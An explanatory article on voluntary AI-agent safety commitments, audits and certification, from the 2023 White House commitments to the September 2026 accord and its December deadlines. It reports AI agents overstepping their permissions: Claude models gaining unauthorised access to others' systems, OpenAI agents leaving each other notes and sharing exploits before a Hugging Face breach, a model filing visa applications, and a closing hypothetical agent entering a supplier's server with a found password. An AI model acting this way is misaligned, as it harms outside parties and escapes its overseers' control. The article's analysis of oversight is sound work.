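# Voluntary safety commitments for AI agents, and how outsiders can verify and certify them

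## What agents, commitments, audits and certificates are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account. Two kinds of company are responsible for most agents. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers run an agent in their own business or offer it to customers, often on another company's model. Both have made public promises about how they test, monitor and release their systems. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law required it. The White House accord, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a recent example.

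A customer, insurer or government that wants to rely on a promise needs a way to check it. Other industries have long done this with tests, audits, certificates and checks on the auditors, each of which gives a different kind of assurance.

### The parts of an agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, asks for a photograph, sends $40 back to the customer's card and records the case. Nobody scripted that sequence. A simple chatbot could only have told the customer how to apply for a refund. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person. If the payment system rejects the refund because the order is too old, the agent might look for a rule on exceptions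 or pass the case to an employee.

There is no agreed list of an AI agent's components. Anthropic counts four, while IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, has eight. Five are enough to follow most disputes about commitments and audits.

| Part | In the refund agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that interprets the customer's message and picks the next step | The frontier lab |
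| Instructions | Text setting out the refund policy and when to ask an employee | The deployer, on top of behaviour the lab trained into the model |
| Tools | The order database, the payment system, email | The deployer chooses them; other companies often run them |
| Permissions | Read any order; pay up to $50 without approval | The deployer |
| Monitoring | A log of every step; an alert if refunds suddenly rise | The deployer for its own systems; the lab for traffic to models it hosts |

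Permissions limit an agent more reliably than instructions do. If the shop writes "never refund more than $50" into the instructions, the model will usually comply, but it can make mistakes, and an attacker can persuade it to break the rule. If the shop sets the limit in the payment system, a larger refund fails whatever the model does. IMDA recommends this kind of hard limit wherever possible. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides the steps for itself). A refund agent that follows a fixed script but can pay out $5,000 has little autonomy and can still do a lot of damage.

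*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties with some control over an agent. The model developer broadly sets what the system can do and how it behaves. The system deployer writes the instructions, connects the tools and builds the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to delegate the shopping.

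Sometimes one company fills both roles. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the surrounding software in its ChatGPT Agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that the roles are more often split. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers build agents by filling in templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. The customers cannot inspect the model, and they may use their agents in ways HubSpot did not foresee.

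A company can only keep promises about the parts of an agent it controls. A lab can promise to test whether its model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a customer's email, but it cannot promise that a shop that uses the model will cap refunds. The shop can promise the cap, but it has to rely on what the lab says about the model.

### Why promises written for chatbots fit agents badly

A chatbot usually causes harm through a person, such as someone who runs malicious code it wrote. An agent can cause harm directly, as in Staufer and colleagues' example of an agent that hacks websites on its own. A promise about a chatbot can therefore focus on what the model writes. Such a promise would miss the main risk with the refund agent, which could send a courteous and accurate message while paying the wrong person. Some effects of an agent's actions are also hard to reverse. Anthropic has already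 reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Failures also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Real steps are not independent, since an agent may notice and repair an earlier mistake or build on it. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure early on and then orders far too much or too little stock. A test that scores single answers will not catch this, so IMDA advises deployers to test the whole workflow repeatedly, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order.

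An agent can also change while its model stays the same. If the shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the same mistake can cost a hundred times as much. If it lets the agent open web pages, strangers can plant instructions in those pages for the agent to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. A lab that promised to run safety tests before releasing each new model would keep its promise in both cases without testing anything. IMDA therefore lists changes of tools alongside changes of model as reasons to review an agent again. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, lists how much an agent must change before it should lose its certificate as an open research problem.

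Companies publish little about the safety of their agents. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system card (a developer's published account of its safety tests). They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these companies may well test in private, since the study covered only public material, but buyers cannot tell which ones do. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone can give buyers and regulators false assurance.

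Testing models is still useful. Almost all the agents in the index run on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a weakness that testers find in one model may affect many products. Someone also has to examine the instructions, tools and permissions that each deployer adds.

### Who does the assessing

The standard vocabulary here comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a document from the two main international standards bodies. It sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment. Suppose the shop bought its refund agent from a software vendor:

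- If the vendor tests the agent, that is a first-party assessment, or self-assessment.
- If the shop tests it before buying, that is a second-party assessment, because the shop has an interest as a user.
- If a testing firm that is independent of the vendor and has no interest as a user does it, that is a third-party assessment.

An assessment by an outside consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control still counts as first-party, not third-party. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the result, which can be understood as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one vendor could be independent and still have a reason to assess that vendor leniently.

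In a self-assessment, the vendor knows the system best and can see all of it, but outsiders can't compare or confirm the results. Anthropic acknowledges that each company tests resistance to prompt injection with its own methods and that "none are independently verified". A shop can run its own trials, but it will rarely see inside the model, and it will naturally look for what might cost it money before what might hurt others.

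### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation is a test of what a model or agent can do or tends to do. A tester might send the refund agent 1,000 invented requests, hide malicious instructions in 200 of them, and count the payments that break the shop's policy. The count might be six, but deciding whether six is acceptable is not part of the evaluation.

An audit is an outside examination of a company's claims, systems and practices against criteria, using non-public evidence. Criteria are the written requirements against which an assessor judges a claim, and the auditor needs them before the work starts. An auditor of the refund agent would look at the six bad payments, but would also ask whether the tested version is the one the shop runs, whether the logs show that large refunds really went to an employee, and whether anyone acted on the alerts. (ISO/IEC uses "audit"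 more broadly, so that a company can audit itself. The narrower sense is the useful one when outsiders have to rely on the result.)

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, separates testing and assurance into two layers. Testing generates evidence about the system, and an independent practitioner then weighs that evidence and gives an opinion on which others can reasonably rely. Brown takes this structure from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside historical financial accounts. The standard separates five roles. In the shop's case, these might be filled by the vendor, which is responsible for the agent; a specialist laboratory, which measures its behaviour; a payment company, which commissions the audit; an audit firm, which gives the opinion; and the shop and its insurer, which rely on that opinion.

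The opinion can also be stronger or weaker. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor states a positive conclusion, for example that the agent met the criteria. With "limited assurance", the auditor reports only whether they found anything suggesting a material misstatement. Brown writes for BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, and so has a stake in this model, but accountants used it long before anyone audited AI systems.

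Certification is a third party's formal statement that a defined product or management system met a standard, valid for a stated time. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a declaration when a company makes it about itself. Readers should first check whether a certificate covers a product or a management system. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shows that the vendor has conforming policies and procedures for handling AI risk, but not that the refund agent pays the right people. Brown points out that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased results. HubSpot's agents are a milder case of the same gap. Staufer and colleagues found that the company holds compliance certifications and had an outside firm try to break into the product, but published neither the method nor the results.

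Every audit and certificate also has a scope, meaning the versions, tools, permissions, sites and risks that it covers. A certificate for version 3 of the refund agent with a $50 limit does not cover version 4, or version 3 with a $5,000 limit. To keep a certificate valid, the certifier repeats some of its checks, a process ISO/IEC calls surveillance. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the standard. A valid certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

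Accreditation is a check by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditation body examines the firm that certifies the refund agent, but never certifies the agent itself. Its authority may come from a government, from contracts or from acceptance in the market.

### From promise to behaviour

The vendor might promise that its refund agent is safe and keeps people in control. No one can audit that promise because it includes no standard to measure the agent against. Brown gives the same reason why "the system is fair" can't be audited. To make the promise testable, the vendor has to turn it into a claim, which is a statement about a named system or practice that is precise enough to be found true or false. An example is "Between January and March, version 3 sent every refund above $50 to an employee for approval." The logs and test results are the evidence.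 An assessor checks them against the criteria and issues a report or a certificate. If the claim turns out to be false, the vendor should face a consequence, such as losing a contract or its certificate, and that prospect should give it a reason to keep its promise.

ISO/IEC uses "verification" to mean checking a claim about the past, like the one above, and "validation" to mean confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. Customers mostly care about future use, for which an assessor can offer only validation.

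The chain from promise to behaviour can break at any of its seven links:

1. The promise may cover only the model, and leave out the tools and permissions through which the agent does harm.
2. The claim may be too vague to be false, or so narrow that its truth reassures nobody.
3. The evidence may come from a set-up that no customer uses, or sit in logs that another company will not share.
4. The assessor may lack the skill or the access to find the problem, or may depend too much on the vendor's fees to report it.
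5. The report may stay secret, or the certificate may lead buyers to assume a wider scope than it has.
6. The consequence may never arrive, because nobody with power over the vendor reads the report or is willing to act on it.
7. The behaviour may stay the same, because the vendor finds the penalty cheaper than the repair or fixes only what the assessor measures.

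## What companies promised about agents from 2023 to August 2026

Most of the safety promises AI companies made between 2023 and August 2026 were about models. Companies promised to test new models before release, and many promised to hold back any model that proved too dangerous. They promised far less about the tools, permissions and approvals that determine what an agent can do with a model. Guidance written for agents covers much of this, but companies don't have to follow it.

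### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. Five of them bear on safety testing and security:

- Red-team major new models, which means attacking them to find their flaws, with help from independent experts.
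- Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- Protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
- Reward outsiders who find and report unsafe behaviour.
- Publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests and limitations.

The text mentions agents only as a subject for red-teaming. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to tool use, including a model's capacity to control physical systems, and to whether a model can copy itself. Because they promised only to test for these things, a company could find that its model misuses a payment tool, publish the finding, release the model anyway and still have kept its word. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the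 companies had not said how red-team results would affect a decision to release, or whether outside experts would test the final version of a model or an earlier one that might still change.

The promises about particular models were also narrow, applying only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. They did not require a company to red-team a new agent built on GPT-4.

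A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, followed in September 2023. It determined which models were covered by comparing them with each company's own best model, so a company behind the frontier had to test its next big model even if a rival already sold a better one. It also slightly weakened the testing promise by asking companies to consider each risk only where it was relevant to the model's capabilities and use. Neither version assigned anyone to check whether companies complied. The companies intended both versions to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

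### Seoul and the frontier safety frameworks

All seven of the July 2023 companies made a further promise at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, along with nine others, Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More organisations had signed by February 2025, when the UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

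Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each framework must explain how the company measures the risks of its models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company will do to stay below that threshold. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risk below that threshold.

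This closed part of the gap that Ee and O’Brien had found, because a bad test result now had a consequence. For cyberattacks, a framework might work like this:

1. The lab sets a threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.
2. It tests each new model against that threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring or a shorter list of approved users.
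4. The lab decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and releases the model or holds it back.

OpenAI adopted a policy of this kind, its Preparedness Framework, in 2023. Three years later it released Astra, the first model to reach the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The Seoul promise allows a company to deploy a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough, so the release did not in itself break the promise. But the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards itself. It can also rewrite its framework, as some labs have done.

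The Seoul promise could apply to agents because the word "system" is broad enough to include a model together with its tools. The word "develop" also covers the time before release, when a lab may already use the model internally. However, the thresholds concern severe risks, so an agent that sent refunds to a thousand wrong customers would fall far below them.

AI risk frameworks generally pay little attention to agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report from an international scientific meeting with a companion report on agents. It describes one framework that gives them more attention, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. That framework calls for identifiers for agents, alerts when an agent behaves oddly, and a way to undo what it has done.

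The Seoul announcement gives outsiders a small role. Companies take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. The announcement does not appoint anyone to check whether a company follows its own framework.

### The EU Code of Practice

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

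The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported.

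Signing changes how a company proves that it obeys the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) describes the difference:

| | A company that signs | A company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Can rely on the code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55 of the Act | Has to show compliance by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the code |
| Enforcement | The Commission concentrates on whether the company follows the code | The company may face more requests for information and for access to test its models |
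| Leaving | Can withdraw at any time, but the legal duties remain | Can sign at any time |

A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way. The Commission's AI Office also promised to assume good faith and work with companies that signed early but did not put every measure in place immediately. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were set to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

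The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) lists risk assessment, safety testing, incident reporting and governance among the subjects the code covers. Casper and Mindermann point to another commitment, under which providers of the most advanced models have to keep assessing and reducing risks after release. This matters for agents because it could catch problems that appear only once customers have connected a model to new tools.

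Even so, the code is for companies that provide models, so a shop that runs a refund agent on someone else's model can't sign it to vouch for that agent.

### Testing by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

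The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers check whether a model can write an attack that it would normally refuse to write.

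These promises gave outsiders better access than any earlier ones, but they still fall well short of an audit. CAISI measures capabilities that matter for national security, and any resulting improvements by companies are voluntary. NIST's announcement does not mention agents, although CAISI has separately studied how attackers hijack them. According to a source cited by Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI was told to take the announcement down soon after it appeared, while the White House worked on a different plan.

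That plan became an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
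- help the government choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order does not mention CAISI, though NIST's director has a consulting role. It also bars using these provisions to require a licence for new models.

Officials presented the finished framework at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended, and those present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the document and did not let the companies photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory.

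Outsiders know about the framework only from people at the briefings, who told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

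Nolan sees the limit on employees as a response to earlier proposals, which often ignored how labs use unreleased models themselves. A promise to finish testing before public release does not prevent harm during the testing, as a recent incident at OpenAI had shown. In early May, OpenAI's agents were evaluating an unreleased model and struggling with the security tasks they had been given. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later shared partial exploits there. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to this behaviour.

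The August framework probably wouldn't have prevented it either. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which left out the earlier months of internal use. Axios found in September that the final version also had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests classified, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass them. The case for keeping the companies' duties secret seems weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that Nolan quotes, argues that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Independent auditors also cannot check whether a company is meeting its duties if they are not allowed to read them.

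### What deployers have promised

Microsoft and Amazon signed the July 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and Microsoft also has a CAISI agreement. All of these treat them mainly as makers of models. For the agents that they sell or host, they have published product features and advice. Casper and Mindermann collected many examples from them and from comparable companies:

- **Amazon Web Services** recommends starting agents under mandatory human oversight, and designing them to lose autonomy automatically after a security event.
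- **Microsoft** recommends separate controls over how an agent's memory is read and written, so that a planted falsehood can't easily spread.
- **Google Cloud** gives each agent its own identity, tied to the environment where it runs, so that stolen credentials are useless elsewhere. It has also suggested grouping an agent's actions so that they can be reversed together.
- **IBM** has a framework with a ladder of responses to a misbehaving agent. An operator can slow its tool calls, cut it off from sensitive resources or, in the worst case, shut it down for good.
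- **OpenAI** runs its coding agent, Codex, with network access off by default and lets it edit files only in the active workspace.

These measures address what agents do, which the labs' joint promises mostly neglect, but they are not commitments. OpenAI's default setting describes a product at one point in time, and Amazon's advice describes what a careful customer would do. A buyer who needs a safeguard to stay in place should have it written into the contract.

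Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, was not among the first 16 Seoul signatories and is not on the Commission's list of signatories to the EU code. ServiceNow, another business software company, signed the code, but its signature covers the general-purpose models it provides, not every agent its customers build.

Deployers are well placed to make promises that others can check, while no lab can make a simple promise about everything its model might do. If the shop promised to keep its $50 refund limit, an auditor could check that promise against the payment system's settings and a sample of refunds.

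### What guidance for agents asks

Casper and Mindermann's companion report, published in July 2026, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The wider project had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. For most principles, the companion report divides the work among the companies involved, such as the agent's developer, the deployer and the cloud platform.

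For the shop with the refund agent, the main duties would be:

- **Permissions.** Give the agent only the access that its current task requires, and require fresh authorisation for anything else.
- **Identity.** Give the agent its own credentials, and renew or cancel them when the agent or its model changes.
- **Testing.** Decide how much autonomy the agent should have, and test its actual connections to the order database and payment system.
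- **Human approval.** Have an employee approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but don't send so many requests that employees stop reading them.
- **Logs and monitoring.** Keep logs that nobody can quietly alter, and set alerts for unusual behaviour. The monitoring should not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.
- **Stopping.** Decide in advance what would make the shop pause the agent. Whoever controls the environment where it runs should also be able to reverse its effects where necessary.

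Singapore's IMDA asks for much the same in its framework. It also tells organisations to establish who is accountable for each agent, and to check after launch that the agent still works as expected. IMDA has also applied the framework to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and recommended putting the kill switch in a separate part of the system that the agent can't tamper with.

Casper and Mindermann call their findings exploratory. They found the clearest agreement on limiting permissions, and much less established practice for groups of interacting agents. The companion report also recommends that third-party evaluators verify that agents meet the criteria for deployment, but as guidance it can't require deployers to hire one.

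### The promises compared

In this table, "explicit" means the source named in the column heading states the duty, "implied" means the duty follows from something else in the source, and "absent" means the source does not include it. The rows on permissions, approval, stopping and logs cover an agent's own actions.

| Duty | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 (announcement) | EU code (official summaries) | CAISI 2026 (announcement) | August 2026 framework (order and press reports) | Singapore guidance for agents |
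|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Limits on permissions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit |
| Human approval | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit |
| Monitoring | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Implied | Absent | Explicit |
| Ability to stop the agent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit |
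| Logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit |
| Incident reports | Implied | Absent | Explicit | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Use inside the lab | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Implied |
| Outside assessment | Explicit | Implied | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

Some of these marks cover very different commitments. In 2023, "outside assessment" meant assessment by invited experts, but under the EU code it means that a regulator can request access to a model. The August framework requires logs of which people used the model, but not of what an agent did with it. A company's promise to withhold a dangerous model does not commit it to ensuring that someone can stop an agent partway through a task.

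The gaps in the middle of the table exist partly because the promises came from labs, which do not control most deployers' permissions or approval rules. But labs do control both for their own products, such as Codex, and for the agents they run internally, so they could have promised more.

### A vague clause and a precise one

In July 2023, seven companies promised that their red-teaming would give "significant attention" to "the effects of system interaction and tool use". The clause sets no minimum number of tests, no list of tools and no pass mark. Suppose two labs are each about to release a model that will power refund agents. The first builds a simulated shop and spends a month attacking the agent with forged receipts and malicious emails. The second gives one tester an afternoon and writes a paragraph about the results. Both can claim to have given tool use significant attention.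 The clause does oblige a lab to do something about tool use, and a separate sentence obliges it to disclose its red-teaming procedures, but an assessor could prove a breach only if a lab had done almost nothing.

The executive order of June 2026 has a more precise clause, under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order binds officials, not companies, but a lab that agreed to this clause would have to give the government access to the covered model before any other trusted partner. To check that the lab had complied, an assessor would need to know whether the model was covered and when the government and the first partner each got access. The lab's records should show both dates, but an outsider might not be able to confirm whether the model was covered, because that depends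 on the NSA's decision and a classified test.

The precise clause is easier to check but not very demanding. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that gave the government one day would comply. If officials found a serious flaw in that time, the lab would not have to fix it or delay the release under the clause. Replacing "up to" with "at least" would guarantee testers 30 days, but the clause would still need to specify what happens if they find a problem.

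## The White House accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies each promised to hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review their safety controls. The White House commitments of 2023 included neither promise. President Trump met the companies' leaders and published the accord the same day, so outsiders can read its terms. They still can't read those of the August framework.

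The document is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name is misleading, because the promises cover the models companies have now as well as any that might one day outsmart people. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

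### Who signed and who did not

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Accounts of a later meeting in December list SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk heads both. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, the people at the September meeting included Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

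Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both had signed the main earlier commitments. Their absence matters more for agents than for models, because many businesses build and run their agents on Microsoft's or Amazon's platforms, using models from OpenAI or Anthropic. For example, when a shop runs its refund agent on Amazon's cloud with a Claude model, Anthropic's promise of an outside audit covers its controls on the model, but Amazon has made no matching promise about the platform. Salesforce and ServiceNow did not sign either. The accord therefore covers labs, and it covers deployers only where a lab sells or uses its own agents.

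### The four steps

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

The accord's controls fit agents better than its other parts do. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a report for the privacy association IAPP, quotes a clause under which oversight staff must have enough power to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems" in unintended ways. (Duball's quotation has "intended", presumably a slip.) This clause obliges companies to prevent a particular kind of harm, whereas the 2023 commitments obliged them to test what a model could do with tools. A lab might prevent such harm with a network rule that blocks every address outside a short list, or with passwords that expire when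 the agent's task ends.

Under the second step, the company must "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. It is harder to measure than capabilities, because a lab can count how many test networks a model breaks into, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave badly in use. The monitoring team therefore also needs to see what agents do in real work.

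An outside auditor then examines the company. Duball describes the requirements for this step as broad. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg spoke of outside "auditors and evaluators" after the meeting. An evaluator examines a lab's models rather than the company, so a lab that hired only an evaluator could say that an outsider had examined its models even though nobody had examined the company.

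Finally, an independent committee of the board reviews how the company is doing. Accounts differ on what the committee reads. Zuckerberg said boards would review the auditors' reports, while Duball writes that the committee reviews internal progress reports on the company's controls. The difference could decide whether the arrangement works, because if directors see only what management writes, an executive who dislikes the auditor's findings can soften them before they reach the board.

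### The task force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

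The task force took its first action before its first official meeting. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. In response, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Gold (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

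The accord's four steps don't include reporting incidents to the government, so this request goes further than what the companies signed. It also came before there was a proper way to comply. Michael's job is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Until companies know which events to report and how many hours they have, each will have to guess what "delayed" means.

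The task force met officially on 15 October and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Counting from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk:

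- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses;
- "model control and accountability", which is the closest of the three to the problem of agents that exceed their permissions.

The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

### The dates agreed in December

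The September accord gave no dates. On 3 December 2026 the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published on X that evening. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, described them as deadlines for the four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". The first two columns below follow the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third gives the least a company could do and still meet its commitment.

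| Deadline | Commitment | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team of any size, perhaps an existing one with a new name |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract, with the work to start later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published plan, with distant dates |
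| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A written standard that only the company has seen |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | An honest attempt to arrange the meeting |

Most labs will probably do more than this, and some already have safety teams and outside testers. But an outsider who wants to show that a company broke its word can point only to these commitments. The last one would be almost impossible to break, because a company that held its meeting in March could still say it had aimed for January.

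The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor needs criteria before starting work, but companies can hire auditors a month before the companies' standards have to exist. An auditor who starts on 2 January may therefore have to wait, use someone else's criteria, or help write the company's, which would mean later judging its own work. Similarly, if the board committee meets on 31 January, it may be reviewing compliance with standards that the company finished the same week, probably without a completed audit.

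The schedule improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, because the December dates apply whether or not a release is near. Under the 2023 commitments, a lab's duties began when it was about to release a major new model. The new commitments could therefore also cover models that a lab uses only internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The five commitments don't specify whether they extend to internal use, so the companies will have to settle this in their roadmaps and standards.

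### How one finding might travel

Suppose that in February 2027 a signatory lab asks a coding agent to find out why a test program runs slowly. The agent has permission to read and edit one folder of code. It finds a password in an old log file and uses it to enter a storage server owned by one of the lab's suppliers. It copies a file from the server, fixes the program and reports that the task is complete.

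The next morning an alert reaches the lab's new monitoring team, which has to decide how to classify the event. The password was valid, so an engineer might call it a housekeeping mistake by the lab and delete the log file. But the accord's clause covers access as well as hacking, and neither the lab nor the supplier intended the agent to enter that server. If the team agrees that this was rogue behaviour, then under the October instruction the lab is to report it to the government and fix it at once. The lab may do neither if the team decides it was a housekeeping mistake.

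The team may also want to switch off all similar agents until it knows how many other passwords are exposed. The engineers who depend on those agents will object. Under the accord, oversight staff should have sufficient power, but the December commitments don't say whether they can overrule a product team. It is realistic to worry that oversight staff would be ignored. On the day of the signing, as Duball recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach.

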